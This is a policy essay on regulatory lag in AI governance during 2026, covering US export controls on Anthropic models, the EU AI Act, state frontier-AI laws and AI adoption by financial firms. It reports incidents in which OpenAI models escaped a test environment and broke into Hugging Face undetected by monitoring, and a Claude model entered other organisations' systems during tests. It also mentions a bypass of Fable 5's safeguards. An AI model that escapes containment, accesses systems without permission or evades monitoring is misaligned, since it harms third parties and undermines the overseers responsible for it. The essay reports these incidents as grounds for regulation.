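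The announcement also brought Anthropic much publicity. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security specialist Bruce Schneier called the programme "a fantastic PR move" and denied that Mythos was better than other models at finding flaws. Schneier is right that outsiders could not check most of Anthropic's findings. But Britain's AISI ran its own tests, and Mythos was the first model to complete both of the institute's simulated multi-step attacks. A government with its own testers depends less on a company's description of its product, though it still needs the company to provide the model.

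### A voluntary review

The White House had planned for President Trump to sign an AI executive order on 21 May with technology executives present. Newsday reported that Trump cancelled the event because of the order's wording, saying that nothing should get in the way of America's lead over China. He signed executive order 14409 without a ceremony on 2 June. Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026) reports that the earlier draft had asked companies for 90 days of access to advanced models before release, and the final order asked for up to 30.

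The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave agencies 60 days to design the review. The National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic intelligence, would use classified tests to measure models' cyber abilities and set a threshold for them. A developer whose model crossed the threshold could let the government examine the model for up to 30 days before releasing it to trusted partners, whom the developer and the government would choose together. The order expressly ruled out using its section on the review to make licences or approval compulsory for AI models.

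Other parts dealt with defence. The Treasury had 30 days to set up a clearinghouse that would coordinate the search for flaws and the distribution of patches. CISA had the same deadline to issue new directives, and its three-day patching rule followed on 10 June.

The Congressional Research Service identified several ways the voluntary review could fail. A major developer might refuse to take part, the threshold might leave out dangerous models, or 30 days might be too short to find the problem. The order also provided no new money, and the Treasury had not specifically requested any for the clearinghouse in its next budget. Some of the order's tasks resembled those in President Biden's 2023 order, which had required developers of the most powerful models to report their safety tests. Trump had revoked that order in January 2025, so part of the work in 2026 was rebuilding what the government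 had recently had.

By September the framework existed, but the public could not read it. On 9 September a coalition of advocacy groups wrote to Trump asking him to publish it (ARI, *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026).

### Eighteen days of export controls

A week after the order, Anthropic released two models built on the same system. Claude Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small number of Glasswing partners for defensive work. Three days later, at 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. From then on, it needed a licence to give any foreign national access to either model and faced civil and criminal penalties if it disobeyed, according to a Bloomberg report reprinted in News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs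 on top AI models* (2026).

The government had learned that researchers at Amazon had found a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards.

The restriction applied to foreign nationals inside the United States as well as abroad, including Anthropic's own employees. American export law can treat giving controlled technology to a foreign national in the country as an export, known as a "deemed export". Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) announced that the company was switching both models off for everyone, because it had no reliable way to check users' nationality immediately. The shutdown also cut off American customers and the defenders who had just received Mythos 5. Anthropic's other models stayed available.

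The letter relied on two existing powers, described in Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), so Lutnick did not need a new law. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows the Commerce Department to put interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. Under a separate regulation, the department can tell a company that a particular export needs a licence because the item might reach military intelligence services in countries such as China or Russia. Lawyers call this notice an "is informed" letter. It binds only the company that receives it and takes effect without a vote in Congress or a public consultation.

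The letter also does not need formal approval from the State, Defense and Energy departments, which review ordinary licence applications. Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, told a House committee this in July (S&P Global, 2026). With so few people having to agree, the Commerce Department could decide within days.

Whether the powers really stretched that far is less clear. Mayer Brown found three novelties in the letter:

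- The department had never before treated an AI model itself as controlled technology, as distinct from its source code or its weights, the numbers that a model learns in training.
- Fable 5's users sent questions to Anthropic's computers and got answers back, without receiving the model. In 2009, 2011 and 2014 the department had advised that using software remotely in this way was not an export. A bill before Congress would extend its powers to remote access, which suggests that the bill's supporters thought it lacked them.
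- The regulation concerns military intelligence in certain countries, but the letter required a licence for every foreigner in the world.

An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada asked a court to set the order aside, arguing among other things that the department had exceeded its authority.

Anthropic's technical staff met Commerce officials in Washington the following Monday. On 26 June a second letter allowed a list of approved organisations and Anthropic's foreign employees to use Mythos 5. The letter referred to "significant progress" in the talks, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). The list included over 100 American companies and agencies, according to Bove's *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (2026). Lutnick withdrew the remaining controls on 30 June, and the public could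 use Fable 5 again the next day.

In return, Anthropic agreed to look for security risks and fix them, to work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and to report malicious activity. Lutnick kept the option of restoring the controls if the company broke its promises or circumstances changed, according to Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company would let officials test both a model and its safeguards before release, notify them of serious weaknesses, and provide staff and computing power for joint research. It had also trained a new filter that blocked the reported method in more than 99% of cases, but also blocked harmless programming requests more often.

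### Was fast action good action?

Lutnick's letter said the reason for the order was that military intelligence in China, Russia or elsewhere could use the models, according to a Reuters report in the Miami Herald. Kessler told Congress that the department had relied on the government's own assessment of the risk. Kessler would neither confirm nor deny a Wall Street Journal report that Amazon's chief executive had raised the matter with the White House, but said the decision "wasn't based on a phone call".

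The government had a reasonable case for acting first and investigating later. Officials can restore access to a model within a day, but they can't take back data that a foreign service has stolen. If the safeguards had failed badly, each day of discussion would have given attackers another day to use the model. The government also seems to have tried persuasion. Bove cites a Politico report that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had resisted requests to withdraw Fable 5 voluntarily.

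Anthropic replied that the danger remained even though the order had removed a model. It gave the same task to other models, and weaker ones found the same flaws. Every model it tried, including its own small Claude Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could produce the one attack demonstration in Amazon's report. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, but the government published no tests of its own that contradicted it. According to Anthropic, researchers at the Commerce Department's testing centre considered even the original safeguards extraordinarily strong.

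If Anthropic was right about the comparison, the events of 12 June took very little from foreign services, while legitimate users lost their most capable tool. The company also warned that applying the same standard to everyone would stop nearly all new frontier models, because no developer can yet block every way around its safeguards. It supports a government power to block unsafe models, but wants a law that sets out a transparent process and technical grounds for doing so.

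On 18 June, two Democrats and two Republicans in the House asked Lutnick for the evidence. In their *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026), they also asked whether unrestricted models had the same ability, whether Anthropic had a chance to fix the problem first, and what would end the order. They questioned whether the department had skipped the interagency consultation and public notice that the 2018 act requires before the department adds an emerging technology to its controls.

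Regulators also introduced the circuit breakers of 2010 before they had a full diagnosis, but every trader knew what would trigger a halt and how long it would last. Lutnick's order had no published trigger or expiry date, and Anthropic could not know in advance what would satisfy the department. The order came impressively quickly, but the public evidence doesn't show that it made anyone safer. A rule with a stated threshold and automatic expiry after, say, a week could have taken effect just as quickly.

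Anthropic, Amazon, Microsoft and Google have begun to draft a scale that could serve as a threshold. It would rate a weakness by how much it adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it allows, how much skill it takes to use and how easily others could find it. A result that much weaker models can reproduce would score low on the first criterion. Officials would need to check the scores themselves because the companies would be grading weaknesses in their own products.

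The order also made it harder for companies to refuse a voluntary review. Asked how the government could make the next developer cooperate, Kessler said companies now knew it had tools to limit their models if they did not follow the path in executive order 14409. On 26 June OpenAI restricted its new GPT-5.6 to selected partners at the government's request, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the process wasn't quite optimal. The threat of another letter makes a voluntary review more effective, but it leaves companies unsure of the rules. Some European lawmakers called the American power to limit models a "kill switch" and a reason for Europe to have its own AI.

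### Promises with dates

By September, concern had widened in less than six months from criminals and spies misusing models to include models acting in ways nobody asked for. Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta had each disclosed tests in which models got out of their test environments, and Anthropic's had entered other organisations' systems without permission. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the administration's term for AI) therefore asks companies to make sure their models do not hack or access systems in unintended ways.

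Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI signed a two-page safety accord on 29 September. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes its four layers. Companies monitor their models' abilities and behaviour during training and use, an internal team checks that the monitoring works, an outside auditor checks it again, and independent directors receive the reports and make sure problems are fixed. The accord creates no legal duties, though Trump called it morally binding.

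It also had no dates until 3 December, when the White House published deadlines it had agreed with the companies. By 31 December each company is to form the internal team, hire an auditor and announce a timetable for its technical controls. Minimum standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies also aim to hold a first meeting of the board committee by then. Stan (2026) notes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. A company could meet the December deadline for hiring an auditor just by signing a contract, so the implementation lag will continue well into 2027.

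### The preparation window

Anthropic's decision to hold back Mythos Preview gave defenders time to prepare. Helen Toner, in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, calls the time between a dangerous capability's first appearance in a frontier model and its wide availability an "adaptation buffer". She explains that the buffer closes because the cost of reproducing any given capability falls quickly, even as the cost of training the best models keeps rising. A capability that needs a world-class computing centre today may run on an expensive home computer a couple of years later.

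Toner compares this with an imaginary world in which a nuclear bomb needs less uranium every year. Inspectors could at first watch a few large plants, but eventually they would have to watch everyone with a plot of land. Trying to permanently contain an AI ability would likewise become more intrusive and less effective. Toner favours delaying its spread and using the time to strengthen society's defences. Better forecasts would also help, since people could begin preparing before the first model with the ability exists. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) also calls for adaptation alongside measures that restrict what models can do.

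A common estimate is that open models, whose weights anyone can download, trail the best closed models by four to eight months. At that pace, open models would match Mythos Preview between early August and early December 2026, counting from 7 April. The estimate is for general ability, and the lag in cyberattack skills may be different. The lag matters because anyone who has a model's weights can remove its safeguards.

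The window partly closed sooner for closed models, because Fable 5 gave the public access to the abilities of a Mythos-class model after nine weeks. From then on, preventing misuse depended on Fable 5's safeguards. This makes the government's alarm in June easier to understand, even if its remedy was poor.

The most advanced models also keep improving while open models catch up. At AISI's February doubling time of 4.7 months, models' cyber time horizon grows 1.8-fold in four months and 3.3-fold in eight. By the time open models match Mythos Preview, defenders should already be preparing for much stronger models. Toner admits that the buffer may be too short if AI advances very fast or several dangers arrive together.

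Defenders spent the first weeks mainly searching for software flaws. By 22 May Anthropic and about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 serious ones, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* update (2026). Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with an older Claude model. On 2 June Anthropic extended the programme to about 150 more organisations.

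Repairs were much slower in open-source software, which volunteers often maintain. Anthropic had scanned more than 1,000 such projects, and the model rated 6,202 of its findings as serious. Human experts had checked 1,752 of these and confirmed 1,587 as real flaws, but considered only 1,094 serious. Anthropic had reported 530 serious flaws to the maintainers, some without a full check, and the maintainers had patched 75, or 14%.

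The figure is low partly because maintainers normally have 90 days before a flaw becomes public, and many reports were recent. Anthropic also missed some patches that were released without an announcement. But some maintainers could not keep up and asked the company to send reports more slowly. Later progress is hard to follow because Anthropic published a ledger of its reports on 22 May and then did not update it until the programme was almost five months old (Garrity, 2026).

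AI had made it much easier to find flaws, but people still had to check the reports and write patches. More money and staff for maintainers during the window might therefore have done more good than faster scanning. Anthropic donated $4 million to open-source security groups in April, compared with up to $100 million in credits for using the model.

Governments did less with the window than Toner recommends. Toner's examples include a large programme to train and support the operators of critical infrastructure, and plans for recovering from major attacks. The British statement and executive order 14409 are steps towards such measures, and both came within two months. But the American review framework had only just fallen due in August, the early end of the estimated window. Federal agencies' final deadline for CISA's new patching rules is in December, the late end, when the accord's auditors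 will still be a few weeks away.

Smaller organisations are the furthest behind. Executive order 14409 required CISA to make it easier for rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities to get cybersecurity tools, including frontier models where appropriate. These organisations would need staff to act on what the tools find, and the order left the cost of those staff to existing budgets.

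## The EU AI Act, from proposal to enforcement

The American government could restrict Fable 5 three days after its release because it used powers it already had. The European Union set out to write a new law for AI, which took far longer. The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed the AI Act in April 2021 and gained the power to enforce the Act's rules for general-purpose AI models in August 2026. These models, such as the ones behind chatbots, can do many different tasks.

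The Commission proposed the Act before capable AI agents existed, so the early stages show how quickly the EU makes technology law without pressure from them. The Act was not slow by EU standards. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, took 38 months to adopt it, compared with 51 for the EU's data protection law.

| Date | Step | Months since the proposal |
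|---|---|---|
| 21 April 2021 | Commission proposes the Act | 0 |
| 30 November 2022 | OpenAI releases ChatGPT | 19 |
| 14 June 2023 | Parliament adopts its negotiating position | 26 |
| 9 December 2023 | Parliament and Council reach a deal | 32 |
| 13 June 2024 | Presidents of both institutions sign the Act | 38 |
| 1 August 2024 | Act enters into force | 39 |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for general-purpose models begin | 51 |
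| 2 August 2026 | Commission can enforce those duties | 63 |
| 2 December 2027 | Duties for most high-risk systems begin | 79 |
| 2 August 2028 | Duties for high-risk AI in regulated products begin | 87 |

### What ChatGPT changed

The Commission's draft sorted AI by use. It banned a few uses, such as harmful manipulation, and placed strict duties on "high-risk" ones, such as choosing job applicants or assessing borrowers. Most other uses faced few rules or none. A general-purpose model has no single use, so it did not fit any of these groups. *Generative AI Needs Adaptive Governance* (Reuel and Undheim, 2024) explains that such models make other products possible but don't necessarily cause direct harm.

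National governments had noticed the problem before ChatGPT's release. The Council's negotiating position, adopted six days after it, included duties for general-purpose AI but left the Commission to work out the details. ChatGPT then turned a technical question into one of the main disputes of the negotiations. In June 2023 the Parliament voted to put duties directly on the developers of general-purpose models. That November, France, Germany and Italy argued that codes of conduct would be enough.

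The December deal created two levels of duties. All developers of general-purpose models must document them, publish a summary of the training data and have a copyright policy. Developers of models with systemic risk must also assess and reduce that risk, protect the models against theft and report serious incidents.

Dividing the delay into three lags requires a starting date. For general-purpose models, June 2020 is a reasonable choice, because that month OpenAI released GPT-3, an early model that could do many tasks it had not been specially trained for. The recognition lag then ends with the Council's position of December 2022, the decision lag with the signing of the Act, and the implementation lag no earlier than the start of enforcement.

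| Subject of the rules | Recognition lag | Decision lag | Implementation lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| General-purpose models | 30 months | 18 months | at least 26 months |
| Most high-risk systems | no clear starting date | 52 months, from the Commission's 2020 white paper | at least 42 months |

The recognition lag for general-purpose models almost disappears if it is measured from ChatGPT's release. The implementation lag stays the same and is longer than the decision lag. METR estimates that the time horizon of frontier models doubled every seven months from 2019 to 2025. At that rate, it grows about 13-fold in 26 months.

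### A year of duties without enforcement

Developers of new general-purpose models had to follow the rules from August 2025, but the Commission could not investigate or fine them for another year. *EU Commission counts on scientific advisers to bridge AI models’ enforcement gap* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported that the Commission planned to rely on alerts from a panel of independent experts in the meantime. The panel can have done little during that year, because it had only recently held its first meeting when enforcement began (European Commission, *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*, 2026).

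Anthropic announced Mythos Preview during that year. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge of technology, told a member of the European Parliament that requests for information and access to models would become binding in August, Agence Europe reported. Until then, the Commission depended on what companies chose to share. Its AI Office, which supervises general-purpose models, had 140 people, 40 of whom worked on AI safety.

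### Postponing the high-risk rules

Under the high-risk rules, a company has to show, for example, that its hiring software is accurate enough and that people can oversee it properly. Technical standards are supposed to turn such general requirements into tests a company can carry out. The standards were late, and so were many of the national authorities meant to supervise companies. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law amending the Act, gives these two delays as the reason for postponing the duties.

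An amendment to the AI Act postponed the deadline for most high-risk systems by 16 months, from August 2026 to December 2027. The deadline for AI in products that already have their own safety laws, such as medical devices and toys, moved back a year, to August 2028. The Commission proposed the amendment on 19 November 2025, and it entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026). That was six days before the original August 2026 deadline, so companies had spent months preparing for a date that was likely but not certain to change.

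The amendment shows that the EU can change a major law in just over eight months. It also added a ban, from 2 December 2026, on AI systems that make child sexual abuse material or sexual images of real people without their consent. Around the start of 2026, users of the social network X had used its chatbot, Grok, to generate such images of real people on a large scale. A ban within a year is quick for EU law. Lawmakers could describe the harm precisely, few people defended it, and an amendment to the same Act was already under negotiation, none of which was true of general-purpose models in 2021.

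### Counting operations

The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk once its training reaches 10^25 operations. A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching this threshold, or of learning that it will, and can argue that its model is an exception. The rule is appealing because developers can estimate the number of training operations before training begins, when nobody can yet test what the model will be able to do.

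A rule of thumb puts training at about six operations for each parameter and each token. Parameters are another name for a model's weights, and tokens are the words or pieces of words it learns from. A model with 100 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens would need

6 × 10^11 × 1.5 × 10^13 = 9 × 10^24 operations,

which is just below the threshold.

The same model can perform very differently depending on how much computation it uses for each answer. Generating a token takes about two operations per parameter, so an answer of 500 tokens takes about 10^14 operations. If the model first writes 500,000 tokens of reasoning, trying several approaches and checking them, the answer takes about a thousand times as many operations. The model may solve problems it would otherwise get wrong, but its training total is still 9 × 10^24 operations, so the presumption does not apply.

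This gap matters more now than when negotiators chose the threshold in 2023. Bengio and colleagues found that developers increasingly improve models after initial training, partly by letting them compute for longer before they answer. The largest gains were in mathematics, software engineering and science. Some of these later improvements count towards the threshold, including reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success. But this method can add a lot of ability with relatively little computation. Hacker and colleagues cite reinforcement learning and more efficient use of computing power as reasons the threshold already had problems before the Commission could enforce it.

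The threshold also covers many models that no longer stand out. The presumption of systemic risk can apply to a large model that few people use but not to a smaller one built into hospitals or power grids. When developers improved models mainly by training larger ones, the threshold predicted reasonably well which models would be powerful.

### Parts that can change faster

Article 51 of the final Act lets the Commission change the threshold and add other indicators, although Reuel and Undheim thought the Act had no way to update the threshold. The Commission would do this through a delegated act, a measure it adopts under powers the main law gives it. The article lists better algorithms and more efficient hardware as reasons to do so. Once the Commission adopts the act, Parliament and Council have three months to object, or six if either asks for more time. With drafting, the process might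 take most of a year, so it would not necessarily be faster than the 2026 amendment, but it would avoid reopening the rest of the law.

Changing the threshold would not solve the problem of computation during use, but adding test results as an indicator could, if the tests gave a model as much computing time as a determined user would.

The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as having systemic risk, based on criteria that include its size, training data, test results and number of users. The expert panel can prompt a designation by issuing an alert, which needs a simple majority of its members, according to the Future of Life Institute's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts*. Designation is probably the best answer to a small model with surprising abilities because it requires no rule change, though someone has to notice the model first.

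The most detailed rules are in a code of practice, which independent experts drafted with companies, researchers and campaign groups. It came out on 10 July 2025, more than two months late and about three weeks before the duties began. Developers can sign the code to help show that they comply with the Act, or they can show compliance in another way. Meta refused to sign, and xAI accepted only the safety and security chapter.

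A code is easier to revise than a law, and the 2026 amendment simplified the procedure further by removing the Commission's power to approve codes through formal legislation. The European Parliament and Council justified this by citing the codes' "limited legal effect". But the Commission could have used that power to strengthen a code by giving it general validity across the EU.

### The first test

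In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that unreleased models had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Anthropic then disclosed that a Claude model had entered the systems of three other organisations during tests. According to Küsters in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, OpenAI's monitoring had missed its models' activity, and an unrelated outage revealed it about two months later.

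The Commission gained its enforcement powers days after these disclosures. By early September it had sent information requests to more than 30 AI companies, MLex (2026) reported. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic also handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found the documents insufficient and sent both companies formal requests. Virkkunen said in October that the AI Office's requests covered security, outside evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models. On 9 October, the Commission convened a special meeting of the expert panel to discuss incidents in which developers lost control of models.

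*EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that formal investigations could open in December or slip to January. The Commission confirmed only that it was assessing OpenAI's and Anthropic's replies. A December opening would come about five months after OpenAI's disclosure. If the Commission then reached preliminary findings against a company, the company would have at least 21 days to respond. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

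The Act may not cover the incidents at all. Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market or enters service. Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, reads this as exempting all work before any deployment, including deployment inside the company. Küsters thinks the Hugging Face incident probably falls outside the Act's reporting duty because that duty applies to models already on the market. The most demanding tests of dangerous abilities happen before release, so this reading would leave some of the most informative accidents unreported.

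The Commission told MLex that internal use might count as placing a model on the market, and that it would judge each incident separately. Sergey Lagodinsky, a German member of the European Parliament who helped negotiate the Act, replied that this did not give companies enough legal certainty. He thought the Act would need updating if the exemption covered models that break out of tests. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risks, argued that the Act cannot become a "regulatory black hole" once an experimental agent starts acting in the real world.

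The Act's text gives Uuk's side some support. The exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, although its drafters were thinking of planned trials, not escapes. Article 55 also requires developers to assess systemic risks that may stem from a model's development, as well as from its sale or use. The Commission could argue that OpenAI and Anthropic, which have advanced models on the market, failed to assess such risks properly. But the duty in Article 55 applies to those models, and the model that attacked Hugging Face was unreleased. A court may have to settle the question.

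*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) allows the European Commission to keep a model off the European market as an urgent interim measure before formal proceedings begin. There must be a risk of serious damage and initial evidence that the developer has broken the Act. The rules took effect on 10 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026). They contradict Barry Scannell, a technology lawyer, who told MLex that the AI Office could not keep a model off the market and that fines were its strongest tool.

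On paper, this power resembles the one Washington used against Fable 5, except that the Commission must point to a breach of a published law. To use it after an accident during testing, the Commission would first have to get past the dispute about Article 2(8). Scannell's other objection is harder to answer, since a ban achieves little if people can still get the model elsewhere online.

### Three American states

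Three American states have passed narrower laws for the largest AI developers, and did so more quickly.

| Law | Signed | In force | Time from bill to force | Notable duty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | September 2025 | January 2026 | 12 months | Report incidents within 15 days |
| New York, RAISE Act | December 2025 | January 2027 | 22 months | Report incidents within 72 hours |
| Illinois, SB 315 | July 2026 | January 2027 | at most 24 months | Annual independent audits from 2028 |

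The figure for Illinois is an upper limit because the legislature's two-year session began in January 2025. California's safety rules took even less time than the table indicates, because the bill's author added most of them in July 2025, six months before they took effect.

By comparison, the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models took 63 months from the Commission's first proposal to enforcement. But the Act covers every kind of AI in 27 countries, while the US state laws apply to a few companies and mainly require them to publish their own safety frameworks, follow them and report accidents. The state laws could take effect without waiting for technical standards. The drawback is that each company largely sets its own requirements, and Illinois requires audits partly in response. According to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), no other state had required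 such audits.

New York's law covers developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue and allows fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). California has a stricter deadline for incidents that pose an imminent risk of death or serious injury, which developers must report to an appropriate authority within 24 hours.

Reporting deadlines shorten only part of the recognition lag. Before an authority learns of an incident, the developer has to discover it and then report it. In the OpenAI case, discovery took about 60 days. A 15-day reporting deadline would bring the total to 75 days at most, and New York's 72-hour deadline would bring it to 63, saving 12 days, or 16%. Halving the discovery time would save 30 days. Deadlines matter more as monitoring improves, because if a developer finds an incident within an hour, the reporting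 deadline accounts for almost the whole delay.

The definition of an incident matters at least as much. California's definition includes losing control of a model, if it causes death or injury, and a model deceiving its developer to get around controls. Deception counts only if it happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. A break-in at another company's servers that injures nobody might fit neither category.

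The European code of practice is clearer than California's rules on cyberattacks. Signatories should report a serious cybersecurity breach involving their model within five days and serious disruption of critical infrastructure within two. California's rules cover testing better in one respect, because large developers must regularly send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from their internal use of models.

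### Does the law really lag behind?

Some legal scholars think the pacing problem misdescribes how law and technology interact. In *Recurring Dilemmas* (2007), Lyria Bennett Moses argued that much new technology needs no new law, because general rules on negligence, contracts or fraud apply whatever tool a person uses. She distinguished four legal problems that new technology can cause: a new activity may need its own rules, judges may be unsure how an old rule applies, a rule may cover too much or too little, or a rule may have lost its purpose. People who say the law is behind could mean any of these problems, which need different solutions.

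The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) is a current example of a regulator applying general law to AI. It has had the power to act against unfair or deceptive business practices since 1938. In mid-October 2026, it confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI in an investigation that began in the summer, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026). It reportedly asked for documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Later that month, it demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, Axios reported in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (2026).

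A power older than the first electronic computers therefore produced compulsory questions at about the same time as Europe's new AI law. This is good evidence for Bennett Moses's point. Special laws are still necessary, though, because the FTC has to show that a company misled or unfairly harmed consumers, and a company that described its safety practices honestly and lost control of a model might have done neither. General law also works mostly after the fact. The FTC can investigate an accident it has heard about, but the 1938 law doesn't require an AI developer to report one.

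Hacking laws show the second problem on Bennett Moses's list, uncertainty about how existing rules apply. America's main computer crime statute punishes people who intentionally access a computer without authorisation. When an AI agent breaks in and no employee told it to, a prosecutor may struggle to prove that anyone had the required intent. *Structuring Techlaw* (Crootof and Ard, 2021) treats this uncertainty as a basic problem of technology law, separate from disagreement about what the rules should achieve and about which institution should decide. The argument over Article 2(8) shows that the problem can be as bad in a new law as in an old one.

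Delay can also prevent bad rules. Like Collingridge, Crootof and Ard describe drawbacks to both acting early and waiting. If the EU had passed the Commission's draft in 2022, its new AI law would not have properly covered ChatGPT. Reuel and Undheim point out that lawmakers could add the missing provisions only because they were still negotiating. If models like ChatGPT had become popular after the Act became law, it might have been largely ineffective for them.

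Even so, waiting did not give the EU a lasting rule. Negotiators settled on the training threshold in December 2023, and nine months later OpenAI released o1, its first model trained to reason at length before answering. Another year of talks might have produced a better threshold, but the next advance could have weakened that one too. Delay helps most when regulators will soon learn what they need to know. When a technology keeps changing, the power to revise a rule is more useful than a long wait for the right one. Postponing the high-risk duties had a more modest benefit, since it spared companies from guessing what the unfinished standards would require. But people rejected by a faulty hiring system will wait 16 months longer for the Act's protection.

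Meg Leta Jones, in *Does Technology Drive Law?* (2018), rejects the idea that technology is an independent force that law can only react to. People decide what a technology becomes and when to regulate it, so a law may be late because someone wanted it to be. In August 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill on frontier models that was stricter than the later SB 53. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, arguing among other things that it concentrated on the largest models and could give the public a false sense of security. SB 53 followed a year later, after an expert group he had appointed published its recommendations. The delay was deliberate and may have produced a better law.

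EU lawmakers also chose to have a year without enforcement, since they wrote into the Act both the date its obligations began and the later date enforcement would begin. Part of New York's delay was a choice too. The state legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, Governor Kathy Hochul signed it six months later after negotiating changes, and it takes effect more than a year after that. California's comparable law took effect three months after Governor Gavin Newsom signed it.

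## How fast banks and their supervisors adopt AI

The main objection to the claim that AI develops faster than institutions adapt is that slow lawmaking may do little harm if banks, hospitals and power companies are also slow to use AI. A bank takes years to let a new kind of software control anything important, and in that time its supervisors can learn what the software does and adjust their rules. Finance is a good place to test this objection because surveys in 2025 and 2026 covered AI use by both financial firms and their supervisors.

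### From invention to adoption

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor set out the objection in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. They use "normal" to mean that AI will spread over decades, only as fast as people and organisations adapt to it. The word doesn't mean unimportant, since they also count electricity and the internet as normal technologies.

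Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish invention, innovation, adoption and diffusion. Invention produces new methods, such as large language models, and innovation turns them into applications that a business can use. Adoption is a firm's decision to use an application. Diffusion is the wider spread of that use, which may require firms to reorganise and legislators to change laws. Doubling times for AI capabilities describe invention. Narayanan and Kapoor think benefits and risks come mainly from the later steps, so faster invention need not bring faster harm.

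They had earlier listed about 50 uses of machine learning to make decisions about individuals, such as predicting crime or the mistreatment of children. Most relied on statistical techniques that were decades old. One reason is that complex models can fail in ways that tests don't reveal. The software company Epic sold hospitals a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It seemed accurate in Epic's own tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, so in testing the tool was partly repeating doctors' own diagnoses.

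Even where mistakes do little harm, many people can try a technology without using it much. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but workers used it in only 0.5 to 3.5% of working hours.

Narayanan and Kapoor believe regulators can deal with dangerous uses of AI as they appear, and they cite the circuit breakers introduced after the 2010 flash crash as an example. But they say regulation would be harder if firms adopted AI too quickly for regulators to step in in time. In 2025 they had seen no rapid adoption in high-stakes tasks, and they called the adoption rate a key figure to watch. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a reply to their essay, argues that they understate AI's impact but accepts that diffusion is slow in safety-critical fields.

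Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) restated the position this November in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*. They expect capabilities to keep improving quickly and take seriously the prospect that AI will automate AI research, though they see a growing gap between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones. They still think that how quickly people and organisations change will determine how quickly AI affects society. However, they now stress that institutions need "serious reforms" and call resilience the most neglected defence against AI's risks.

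In this form, the argument contradicts the claim much less than it seems to, because it predicts that institutions will have time to adapt, but not that they will use it. Some of the reforms would also shorten that time. Kapoor and colleagues give the example of medicine, where AI may discover drugs quickly but clinical trials take years, and ask how to make testing faster. A bank's long checks on new software are a similar bottleneck. Speeding them up would bring the benefits sooner but leave supervisors less time to prepare.

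### What financial firms do with AI

Much of the recent evidence comes from *The 2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* by the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance (2026). Between October 2025 and January 2026, the centre surveyed 352 financial firms, 146 companies that sell AI to them, and 130 central banks and other authorities. The financial firms included 203 fintechs (companies that build financial services around new technology) and 149 traditional institutions such as banks and insurers.

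Four in five firms were adopting AI in some form, and 40% had moved beyond pilot projects to wider use (47% of fintechs and 30% of traditional institutions). AI agents had spread quickly for such a new technology. About 52% of firms were using them, but more than half of those were still piloting them.

In these percentages, a bank with one small pilot counts as much as one that has reorganised whole departments. More than half of the firms spent less than $100,000 a year on AI, which would barely pay for one engineer in London or New York. Participation was voluntary, so firms keen on AI were probably more likely to answer. Only 19 of the 352 firms had more than 50,000 employees, though the failure of a firm that size would do the most damage to the financial system.

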